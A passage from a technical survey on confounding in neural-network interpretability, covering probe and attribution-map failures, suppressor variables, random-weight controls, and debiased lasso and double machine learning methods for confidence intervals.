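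Only one of the four combinations supports a clear causal conclusion when a feature is relevant. If the experimenter randomises the stimulus, a feature whose average differs between stimuli is an effect of the stimulus. Interpretability researchers can approximate this randomisation by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest. If they use texts collected from the internet instead, topic may vary along with the label, and the conclusion no longer follows. Even with perfect pairs, this method measures only the prompt's effect on the activations and leaves their effect on the output unknown.

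Relevance in a decoding model is inconclusive in both kinds of experiment. For an external label S that affects X₁, which in turn affects X₂, a probe with access to both features has no need for X₂, although X₂ is an effect of S. For a response R, Weichwald and colleagues give an example with a hidden common cause:

X₂ → X₁ ← H → R.

Neither feature causes the response. The probe gives weight to X₁ because X₁ carries information about H. It gives weight to X₂, a suppressor variable, only because X₂ helps cancel noise in X₁.

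Debiasing a probe for an external label can still be useful. If a truth probe relies partly on topic, removing the shared variation may leave an association that holds up better on new topics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts activations that only correlate with the label for some purposes, provided the correlation persists in the data where the probe will be used. But the debiased weights still measure only an association with the label, so they don't establish a mechanism in the network.

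The argument does not apply to outcomes the network itself produces, such as a refusal or a toxic reply. Researchers can use the same activations to study both external labels and the network's outputs. In the work on Gemma-2-9B described earlier, the truth of a statement is an external label, while the model's True or False answer is an output.

Correcting for hidden confounding can therefore support a causal interpretation only when the outcome is the network's own output and the recorded features cover some, but not all, of the paths to it. If they cover every path, there is no hidden confounding to correct. The features have no causal effect on an external label, so a correction can't recover one.

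### An early study that adjusted for topic

The toxicity study by Fotouhi and colleagues falls in that middle ground. They analysed how one MLP at a time affected the toxicity of the model's replies. In their causal graph, the topic of the conversation influences both the question and the toxicity of the reply. The question affects the reply partly through the MLP under study and partly by other routes.

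Fotouhi and colleagues wanted the indirect effect of the question on toxicity, which is the part that passes through the MLP. Let μ(q, q′) be the expected toxicity when the model receives question q but the MLP behaves as it would for question q′. The indirect effect of changing q to q′ is μ(q, q′) − μ(q, q). A researcher could measure this by patching, but they estimated it by reweighting ordinary runs, partly to avoid combinations of activations that would never occur naturally.

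The weights have the form f(q) / f(q | z), where f is a probability density and z is the set of variables to adjust for. A question that is more common among samples with the same z than overall gets a weight below 1. Estimating these densities directly would produce extreme weights, so the researchers used entropy balancing, which finds the most even set of weights that removes the correlation between q and z. They did this once with the topic as z and once with both the topic and the MLP's activations. For each toxic reply, they compared the question with 200 others drawn at random and clamped the top and bottom 5% of the results.

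The data came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for models to complete. Bloomz (25 MLPs) and Phi-3-mini (33 MLPs) generated the completions, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers defined topics by grouping embeddings of the prompts into three clusters. The toxicity rates in the clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini.

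The estimated effect differed less between MLPs after the adjustment, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it had seemed, which matters to anyone hoping to remove it by disabling a few components.

The study is valuable for raising the problem, but its evidence is weak. If the three clusters are about the same size, topic explains only about 0.1% of the variance in Bloomz's toxicity labels. Such a weak confounder seems unlikely to change the ranking of MLPs much. Perhaps adding any extra variable to the weighting flattens the estimates. Repeating the analysis with randomly assigned topics would test this, but the researchers compared their results only with an analysis that used no topics.

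The weighting also needs every question to be possible for every topic and every set of activations. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail because a question determines its activations, and they reduced both to 25 dimensions to lessen the problem. Clustering the question embeddings makes the problem worse, because each question belongs to exactly one cluster and could not have belonged to another.

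The researchers also did not disable the MLPs to see whether toxicity fell, leaving that test to future work. They adjusted only for a confounder they had measured, so others, such as tone, remain hidden.

They also write that activation patching does not remove the influence of confounders. Confounders can still have an influence through the choice of prompts, but they do not confound the effect of a patch on a given prompt. In a frozen network, the arrow from topic to reply in their graph can exist only because they represent the question with 25 numbers, which is incomplete. Those numbers may leave out the topic, which the full prompt contains.

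### Later work

In a study from autumn 2026, Zhu and colleagues examine why one misleading sentence can override a correct diagnosis in medical models that read images and text. They argue that hidden factors such as visual ambiguity inflate rankings of attention heads by activity, so they rank the heads by intervention instead. They first narrow the search to certain layers by patching in activations from a matching input without the misleading sentence, then switch off individual heads. Fewer than 1% of heads had a strong effect on the error and little effect on clean inputs. Switching off the selected heads reduced the rate at which models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. This approach avoids confounding but does not estimate how much confounding had distorted the ranking by activity.

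Xenos and colleagues correct the observational estimate itself. For each concept, they look for directions along which its activations vary a lot and other concepts' activations vary little, then project the steering vector onto those directions. With the skewed training data, the projected vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.543, compared with 0.306 without the projection. The method needs no topic labels, which makes it the closest of these methods to the statistical corrections for hidden confounding. But it needs labelled examples of several other concepts that share the unwanted variation, and it produces a steering vector rather than a score for each feature.

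## Measured errors when concepts are correlated

Fotouhi and colleagues did not know which MLPs produced the toxic replies. In other experiments, researchers built the data themselves or planted a misleading signal, so they could measure each method's error. Most of these experiments score concepts instead of internal features. A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as a patient's sex or the tense of a sentence, and its score is supposed to show how much the network relies on it.

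### Synthetic images with known causes

*ICON decomposition* includes a simulation in which the researchers set the causes. They generated small images of coloured shapes from 16 visual attributes, along with a yes-or-no label and 100 concepts for each image. Fifteen concepts influence the image, and two of those also influence the label. The other 85 have no effect on the image, so a network that sees only the image cannot depend on them. However, 60 of the 85 correlate with one of the 15 that influence the image, at a strength of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

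The researchers trained 90 networks to predict the label, using six versions of the causal graph, five network sizes and three random starts. They defined a concept's true importance in a layer as the share of the layer's variance that comes from setting the concept to its different values. Each method then estimated the importance of 30 concepts from 500 images.

Linear probes score a concept by how well they predict it. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the probes' importance scores for idle concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. For ICON, the method the paper proposes, the factor was 1.0 to 1.2. The probes failed for the same reason as the one-at-a-time slopes described earlier. The image contains no trace of the idle concept itself, but the probe can predict it from the correlated influential concept, which the image does contain.

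Ordinary joint regression solves part of the problem. Regression coefficients and partial R², which is the drop in explained variance when one concept is removed from the regression, did not grow with the correlation. But both gave idle concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even at a correlation of zero. Much of this excess is probably noise from the small sample, since partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy in the last hidden layer, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images.

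To compare total errors, the researchers rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and took half the sum of the absolute differences from the true shares. This error ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no agreement). In the last two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. At the output, which is a single number, partial R² did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes, because their scores measure prediction accuracy and aren't meant to be shares of variance.

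### How ICON divides the credit

ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) predicts the layer's activations from the concept labels. It includes the label that the network learned to predict as one more concept.

ICON starts with partial least squares, a method for relating two large tables whose columns are correlated. It finds the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the concepts that have the largest possible covariance with each other. It then subtracts what these sums account for from the tables and repeats the search on the remainder, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Since the activation sums are uncorrelated with one another, their shares of the layer's variance can be added together.

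ICON then divides each pair's share among the concepts. It ranks them by their squared weights in the pair and enters them in that order into a regression that predicts the activation sum. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond what the concepts ahead of it explain. A concept's importance is its total credit across all pairs. ICON shows any variance that no concept explains as an unexplained share.

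Suppose a layer is a single number equal to concept A, and concept B correlates with A at 0.6. Scored alone, B explains 0.6², or 36%, of the layer's variance. ICON enters A first, and A explains all of the variance, so B scores zero.

The ranking rule is a convention that the researchers chose to reduce false positives, but it can also understate the influence of a concept that matters. If the layer's number is A + 0.9B instead, with the same correlation and equal variances, B matters almost as much as A. But A still enters first, so ICON credits it with all the shared variance and gives A 82% and B 18%. The simulation provides little evidence about this kind of error, because the researchers sampled the 15 influential concepts independently.

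### An artefact that the network never saw

The researchers repeated the comparison on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. They trained a classifier on 19,622 photographs after removing any that showed a microscope lens. They then pasted a lens into some of the melanoma photographs in the test data, varying the share from 10% to 90%, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens reached 12% of the total over all concepts and diagnoses, although the classifier had never trained on a photograph with a lens. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

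Two scores based on concept activation vectors also gave the lens substantial importance. A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space that separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it, and the scores measure how the output changes when the activations move along that direction.

ICON does give the lens a higher score when the lens accompanies melanoma in the training data. In other networks the researchers trained, its score for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43% as the share of melanoma photographs with a lens rose from 0 to 90%.

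The researchers assumed that the lens's true importance was zero because the network had no chance to learn about it, but a network can still react to something unfamiliar. Comparing the network's outputs on the same photographs with and without the lens would show whether this network did.

The researchers also applied ICON to networks that read brain scans, where the true importances are unknown. One network distinguished frequent binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on people among whom sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another network estimated a person's age. The probe ranked employment status as its most important concept after age itself, while ICON gave it almost no importance. A statistical test supports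 ICON's result, since it found no significant evidence that the network's estimate depended on employment status after accounting for age and the other tested concepts.

ICON needs a label for every concept it scores, so it cannot adjust for a hidden confounder. A large unexplained share may mean that an unlabelled concept is missing from the analysis, but it does not show which one, and the share also grows when the network encodes a labelled concept nonlinearly. In the skin-lesion networks, the unexplained share was around 80% or more in every hidden layer the researchers examined.

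### Text with controlled correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a similar test on language models and included SAEs. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. To make two concepts correlate, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, they repeated the sentences that had both. They trained probes and several kinds of SAE on these sentences without changing the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

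For each concept, the researchers found the feature that correlated with it most strongly across 1,007 test sentences. With a good method, this correlation should stay high no matter how strongly the concepts correlate with each other in the training data.

Probes' performance was steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5, and then declined. The same was true of SpADE, an SAE designed to make weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. The performance of SSAEs, which learn from the differences between the activations of paired sentences, was steady up to a correlation of 1.0. Probes still identified the concepts better than any SAE did up to a correlation of 0.9.

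Probes tolerated a correlation of 0.5 here because both concepts occur in the sentences, and a probe can use the sentences that contain only one of them to learn the difference. If each concept appears in half the sentences, 25% of the sentences contain only one of the two at a correlation of 0.5, and 5% do at a correlation of 0.9. Smaller correlations misled probes in the image simulation because the idle concepts were absent from the images, so a probe could only find their correlates. Correlated data are therefore most dangerous when the probe is looking for a concept that the network does not represent at all.

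Each concept was usually spread over about ten SAE features, but most features responded to only one concept. This suggests that steering a feature should change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered the top feature for each concept by setting it to five times its highest value in the training data, then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others.

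Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. A value below 1 means the side effects together outweigh the intended effect. The side effects followed a similar pattern whether the concepts' correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so this correlation is unlikely to be their main cause. Interactions between features do not explain them either, because steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The size of the edit may be partly responsible, since five times the highest observed value is far outside the model's normal range.

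### Features that cancel noise

Correlated features can also produce a high score for a feature that has no association with the label, as with the suppressor variables mentioned earlier. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyses a case with two features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂.

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent of the label. Their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, and their correlation is c. On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance.

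But x₂ does help to predict n₁. The best linear prediction is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ gives

x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂ = y + remaining noise,

where the remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²) instead of s₁². No other linear combination separates the two classes better. The best linear classifier therefore gives the features weights in the ratio 1 to −cs₁/s₂. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5, the weight on x₂ is −1.6, larger in size than the weight on the only informative feature, and the variance of the noise falls from 1 to 0.36.

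*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age even in healthy people, so a good model adjusts a patient's blood pressure for age. Age therefore gets a substantial weight, although it carries no information about the disease by itself.

The 2023 analysis showed that most popular attribution methods, including gradients and permutation importance, give x₂ a nonzero score. The same group had found this in an earlier experiment on synthetic images. Researchers still disagree about whether the score is wrong, given that the model does use x₂.

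Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, because people assume this association when they use the scores to audit models or look for scientific discoveries. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, for instance, an auditor may conclude that the model discriminates, even though the weight may serve to remove that attribute's influence from another measurement.

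*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, defines attribution more narrowly, as the division of a single prediction into contributions from the features, and distinguishes this from any causal claim. By that definition a nonzero score for x₂ is correct, because in the numerical example, raising x₂ by 1 while x₁ stays the same lowers the classifier's output by 1.6.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. Haufe and colleagues also discuss a case in which x₁ = y − x₂, so the best model, x₁ + x₂, always returns y. They write that intervening on x₂ would not affect the model's output. This is true of a change in the world, where raising x₂ lowers x₁ by the same amount. But ablation and steering change x₂ inside the model and leave x₁ alone, so they do affect the output. If the question is which features produce a network's behaviour, a suppressor that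 the network uses is one of them, and it is not an attribution artefact as defined earlier. It would still be a mistake to conclude that x₂ carries information about the label.

The argument is different for a probe because the researcher trains it. The probe may learn to subtract x₂ because doing so improves its prediction, even if the network never performs that subtraction. In that case, the suppressor's weight describes only the probe.

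Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how the same effect can reverse the apparent meaning of a feature. In their example, a patient's blood glucose has an average value of

85 + 0.4 × (carbohydrates at breakfast) + 40 (if the patient has diabetes).

A reading of 129 is equally typical of a healthy patient who ate 110 units of carbohydrate at breakfast and a diabetic patient who ate 10. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Standard Shapley values give breakfast a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease.

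Glucose is a collider in this example, meaning that breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but comparing patients with the same glucose reading creates an association between them. Martin and Haufe's version of the Shapley value calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level from outside, which brings the score for breakfast to zero. The calculation requires a causal graph of the data and assumes no hidden confounders, so it does not help with an unmeasured topic.

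Scoring features one at a time also avoids crediting suppressors and requires no causal graph, but it misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if two features are independent coin flips coded as +1 and −1, and the outcome is their product, the features together determine the outcome even though neither predicts it alone.

### Planted signals in images

Researchers often use attribution maps, which mark the important parts of an image, to look for shortcuts. In a well-known 2019 case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on it. That inference is sound only if the method would not highlight the watermark for a network that ignored it.

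Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and checked that the resulting networks relied on it. They also trained control networks that did not rely on it. Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag even for the control networks. The similarity between the control networks' maps and a map marking only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a measure that is usually well below 0.1 for two random images.

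They also asked 200 people to use different explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who did not know about the possible signals did not conclusively reject the faulty networks, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the group shown scores based on concept activation vectors rejected the networks.

Adebayo and colleagues found fewer false alarms with concept vectors than with attribution maps, but concept vectors performed badly in the skin-lesion test. The difference may come from the data. In the skin-lesion test, the lens appeared only on melanomas, so a concept vector computed from photographs with a lens would partly represent melanoma.

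Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, returned to watermarks, training networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same images. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. They measured accuracy as the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. For networks trained on the first version, this chance was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs, so these networks had learned to use watermarks as a shortcut.

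All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance of that region, while whether the watermark was correlated with the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which contains no information about the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to visually prominent structures.

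Some of the highlighting may still reflect a real influence. The accuracy of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, which suggests that the unfamiliar pattern affected their outputs. This drop also supports the doubt raised above about the microscope lens. But the maps looked almost the same for networks that had learned the shortcut and networks that had not, which is still a serious problem for using them to find shortcuts.

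### Explanations of networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in AI research. Attribution maps, probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

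The paper proposes using such networks as a control. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and scores how well each explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model performed much better than guessing, but on no layer did they perform significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

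In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160m's representations of their names. Probes explained about 45% of the variance using only the token vectors that enter the model's first layer. Passing those vectors through layers with random weights reduced the figure to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than those on the random layers.

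Random layers work this well because they preserve much of the information in the words. A word such as "dreadful" indicates a negative review before the network processes it. If we compare a probe with guessing, we therefore credit the network with information that was already in its input, and the random copies help to measure how much.

A result that passes this test can still be confounded. In the toxicity example, a probe that relies on the topic would probably beat the random copies, because a trained model is likely to represent topics better than a random one does.

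Besides random controls, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify what questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take (such as a linear probe or a small subset of the network's components) and how they measure its errors. They would then report its uncertainty and check whether other explanations fit equally well.

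A toy network shows why the last check matters. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, so whichever unit remains appears to be the whole explanation. The researcher can resolve the ambiguity by setting each unit to 1 separately while the input is 0, because the output becomes 1 in both cases.

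The paper calls this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. It distinguishes this from ordinary sampling error, from explanations that are too simple to fit, and from measuring something other than what the claim is about. Hidden confounding is another example, so statistical corrections for it depend on assumptions such as dense confounding.

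### Which errors come from a common cause

Only some of the errors in these experiments are of the kind that a correction for hidden confounding could address.

| Error | Source of the error | Common cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes credit idle concepts in synthetic images | an influential concept affects the activations and also goes with the idle concept | yes |
| Probes credit a lens that the network never trained on | the diagnosis affects the activations and determined where the researchers pasted the lens | yes |
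| Probes and some SAEs confuse correlated concepts in text | the researchers repeated sentences that had both concepts | no, but the data look the same |
| Steering one concept changes others | the network's response to the edit, and perhaps the size of the edit | no |
| Suppressors receive weight | the feature helps to cancel noise in another feature | not necessarily |
| Attribution maps highlight irrelevant watermarks | the methods respond to prominent edges | no |
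| Probes succeed on random networks | the input already contains the information | no |

Suppressors are the least clear-cut case. The two features may share noise from a common cause, such as the lighting in a photograph, but that cause is unrelated to the label. If the network actually subtracts the noise, an attribution for it has no bias to remove.

Even the errors in the first two rows differ from the problem that the statistical corrections address, because in each case the researchers had labelled the common cause, and it was correlated with only a few of the concepts they scored. In the image simulation, each of the 15 influential concepts was correlated with an average of four of the 60 idle ones. The 8- to 12-fold increase therefore shows that probes can be badly wrong when concepts correlate, but it is not an estimate of the error when an unlabelled topic affects thousands of features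 at once.

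## Confidence intervals for single features with the doubly debiased lasso

Spectral deconfounding, the method of Ćevid and colleagues, shrinks the large common patterns in the data and then fits a lasso. This gives an estimate of every coefficient but no margin of error. If a unit's estimated effect on toxicity is 0.3, the researcher cannot tell whether the true effect could be zero. The doubly debiased lasso produces a confidence interval for one feature at a time. It builds on an older method, the debiased lasso, which assumes no hidden confounding.

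### The debiased lasso

The lasso's penalty pulls estimates towards zero. If the features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the sample, and we divide the error term, ½‖Y − Xβ‖², by the number of samples, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in absolute value to exactly zero. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.8, and a coefficient of 0.1 becomes 0. The estimates don't follow a bell curve around the true value, so the usual interval of about two standard errors on either side is not valid.

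A researcher could instead let the lasso choose the features, run least squares on them, and compute intervals as if the choice were fixed in advance. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, explain that this works only if every nonzero coefficient is large enough for the lasso to find it. With 300 samples, 1,000 features and noise of variance 1, even the weakest version of this requirement would need every nonzero coefficient to be at least 0.11, and few researchers can rule out smaller effects.

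Zhang and Zhang's alternative builds on least squares, where we can get the coefficient of feature j by regressing feature j on all the other features and measuring how the outcome varies with the residual, the part of feature j that the other features do not predict. When features outnumber samples, however, the other features usually predict feature j perfectly and leave no residual. They therefore use a lasso for this regression too, because its penalty prevents a perfect fit.

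Let xⱼ be column j of X, let z be the residual, and let β̃ be the initial lasso estimate of all the coefficients. The debiased estimate is

β̂ⱼ = β̃ⱼ + zᵀ(Y − Xβ̃) / zᵀxⱼ.

The second term measures how much of the outcome left unexplained by the initial lasso varies with z. For uncorrelated features, it adds back exactly what the penalty removed, so 0.8 becomes 1 and 0 becomes 0.1. The debiased estimates are therefore almost never exactly zero, so the researcher has to judge from the interval whether a feature matters.

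Without hidden confounding, the error of this estimate has two parts:

β̂ⱼ − βⱼ = zᵀe / zᵀxⱼ + Σₖ zᵀxₖ(βₖ − β̃ₖ) / zᵀxⱼ,

where the sum runs over all features except j. The first part is noise, which follows a bell curve of known width if e does. The second is the bias that remains from the penalty. It is small because it multiplies two small quantities: the association between z and the other features, and the errors of the initial lasso. A weaker penalty in the regression for feature j reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier. Zhang and Zhang weaken the penalty until the standard error has grown by at most a quarter.

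*Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) repeated part of a 2014 study by Javanmard and Montanari. Their version of the method chooses the equivalent of z by minimising the variance subject to a limit on the bias. In six settings with 1,000 samples and 600 features, the 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 95.8% to 97.1% of the time. The theory requires the number of nonzero coefficients to be small compared with √n / log p, which is about 5 here, but coverage was as good with 30 nonzero coefficients as with 10.

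These conditions were easy because the samples outnumbered the features, each feature had a correlation of only 0.1 with ten others, and there was no hidden confounder. Smith ran each setting only 20 times and recommends future tests on more strongly correlated data.

When the nonzero coefficients were 0.1, Zhang and Zhang's version detected 82% to 86% of them and Javanmard and Montanari's detected 70% to 77%. On a real dataset measuring the activity of 4,088 genes in 71 samples, Javanmard and Montanari's version gave the narrowest intervals, which Smith interprets as better precision. The intervals could also be too narrow, since the true effects are unknown.

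### Double selection and double machine learning

Econometricians developed similar methods for estimating the effect of one variable, such as a policy, when there are many possible controls. They also showed what goes wrong when a researcher chooses controls only by how well they predict the outcome.

Suppose a researcher is studying unit A, which has a correlation of 0.8 with unit B, and B has an effect of 0.03 on the outcome. Both units and the noise have variance 1, and there are 10,000 samples. In a regression on both units, the standard error for B is 0.017, so B is not significant at the 5% level in 56% of samples. If the researcher drops B in those samples, the estimate for A includes part of B's effect and is biased by 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. This bias is more than twice A's standard error of 0.01 in the regression without B, so the 95% interval for A contains the true value in only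 a third of those samples.

*Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012) solves this problem with double selection. The researcher selects the controls that predict the variable of interest, then those that predict the outcome, and runs least squares with every control from either list. In the example, B is certain to be on the first list because it predicts A so well.

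They applied the method to a 2001 study of the effect of abortion on crime rates. The method selected eight to fourteen controls, depending on the type of crime, and the most important was the initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimated effect became too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Double machine learning replaces the lasso with any good prediction method. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, use two equations. In the notation of the unit example, with W for all the other units, they are

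Y = θA + g(W) + noise

A = m(W) + V.

The researcher estimates the functions g and m, subtracts the estimates from Y and A, and uses the residuals to estimate θ. The resulting bias depends on the average product of the errors in g and m. If each function has a typical error of 0.1 and V has variance 1, the bias is at most about 0.01. Subtracting only the estimate of g would leave a bias that depends on the error in g alone and could be ten times as large.

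To avoid overfitting, the researcher learns g and m on one half of the data, estimates θ on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this cross-fitting. They point out that the debiased lasso follows the same principle, with sparse linear functions for g and m.

*Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) shows that double selection and the debiased lasso can both be substantially biased when the lasso misses relevant controls, even with a large sample and few nonzero coefficients. Suppose that 20 uncorrelated controls each have a coefficient of 0.03 in both regressions, and that A has no effect. With 10,000 samples and several hundred candidate controls, the lasso would probably miss all 20. Each missed control adds 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 to the bias, so together they add 0.018, nearly two standard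 errors. *Triple/Double-Debiased Lasso* (2026) proposes a further correction that brings coverage much closer to 95% in such cases, usually with a moderate increase in variance.

In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) review the method and warn that reasonable choices of prediction method can lead to different conclusions. They show this by estimating how pay affects the time it takes to fill online jobs, with controls that include the text of the job descriptions. They also stress that no estimation method can replace the assumptions that connect the data to the causal effect.

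The most important of those assumptions is that the researcher has observed the confounders. The debiased lasso, double selection and double machine learning all require it. If an unlabelled topic affects both the units and the outcome, these methods no longer estimate the true coefficients. At best, they give accurate intervals for βⱼ + bⱼ, and even those intervals may be inaccurate when there are more features than samples.

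### The doubly debiased lasso step by step

Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann combine the debiased lasso with trimming, a form of spectral deconfounding. The singular values of X measure how much the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and a dense confounder makes a few of them very large. The trim transform is a matrix that, multiplied by X, lowers every singular value above the median to the median and leaves the directions as they were. Multiplying Y by the same matrix preserves the linear relation between the two, so the true coefficients are still β. But the confounders' combined effect Xb becomes much smaller, because it lies along directions of high variance. The full procedure for feature j is as follows.

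1. Compute the trim transform Q from X, and multiply both X and Y by it.
2. Fit a lasso to QX and QY. This gives the initial estimate β̃.
3. Remove column j from X, leaving X₋ⱼ, and compute a second trim transform P from X₋ⱼ.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts Pxⱼ from PX₋ⱼ, and call its coefficients γ̂.
5. Compute the residual z = xⱼ − X₋ⱼγ̂.
6. Compute the estimate β̂ⱼ = (Pz)ᵀP(Y − X₋ⱼβ̃₋ⱼ) / (Pz)ᵀPxⱼ, where β̃₋ⱼ is β̃ without its entry for feature j.
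7. Estimate the variance of the noise as σ̂² = ‖Q(Y − Xβ̃)‖² / Tr(Q²). The divisor is the sum of the squared factors by which Q shrinks the singular values, and it makes up for the noise that trimming removes.
8. Report the 95% interval β̂ⱼ ± 1.96 σ̂ ‖P²z‖ / |zᵀP²xⱼ|.

The formula in step 6 subtracts from the outcome what the other features explain, then measures how the remainder varies with z. If P left the data unchanged, the formula would give the ordinary debiased lasso. Cross-validation sets the penalty in step 2 and a starting value for the penalty in step 4. The researcher then adjusts the step 4 penalty until the variance of the estimate is 25% higher, accepting the extra variance to reduce bias.

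To see why the method works, recall that under hidden confounding Y = X(β + b) + ε, where ε combines the noise e with the part of the confounders' effect that the features cannot predict. Writing D for the denominator zᵀP²xⱼ, the error of the estimate is the sum of three parts:

- variance: zᵀP²ε / D
- leftover penalty bias: zᵀP²X₋ⱼ(β₋ⱼ − β̃₋ⱼ) / D
- leftover confounding bias: zᵀP²X₋ⱼb₋ⱼ / D + bⱼ

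The interval accounts for the variance but not the two biases, so it is accurate only if both are much smaller than the standard error. The penalty bias is again a product of two small quantities. The confounding bias includes the combined effect of all the other features' false weights, X₋ⱼb₋ⱼ, which is large in the original data. Trimming makes this term small because b₋ⱼ points along the directions that trimming shrinks.

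Trimming cannot remove the last term, bⱼ, which is feature j's own false weight. It is small only if the confounding is dense. In the earlier example, bⱼ rose from 0.0099 to 0.5 when the confounder affected only one feature, so that feature's interval would be centred on the wrong value.

### Why both regressions need trimming

The first trimming protects the initial estimate β̃ from confounding, but an ordinary debiased lasso would still have trouble with the next step, the regression of feature j on the other features. A hidden confounder makes all the features it affects predict one another, so this regression has many small coefficients, while the lasso is suited to a few large ones.

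In the 100-feature example, the best prediction of X₁ gives each of the other 99 features a coefficient of 0.01. If we ignore sampling error, a lasso with a penalty of 0.2 shrinks each of these to 0.008. The residual z still has a covariance of 0.2 with every other feature, and together their false weights add 0.16 to the estimate for X₁. Including b₁ brings the confounding bias to 0.17, even if the initial estimate is perfect. With 300 samples, the standard error is about 0.05. With a penalty of 1, the lasso would drop all 99 features and the bias would be 0.5, the same as when scoring X₁ alone.

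The features in this example share only the confounder, so the ideal regression would set all 99 coefficients to zero. Trimming brings the lasso close to that ideal by reducing the variance along the shared direction from about 100 to about 1, which leaves very little for the other features to predict.

Guo and colleagues tested a version that trimmed only in the first step. Its scaled confounding bias was almost the same as that of the ordinary debiased lasso, which does no trimming. Its coverage was somewhat better because the initial estimate was better, but still worse than with trimming in both steps.

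### What trimming costs in precision

Trimming discards some information about feature j, which makes the interval wider. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the factors by which P shrinks the singular values, each between 0 and 1. When p exceeds n and the sample is large, the variance of β̂ⱼ is approximately

(σ² / σⱼ²) × ΣS⁴ / (ΣS²)²,

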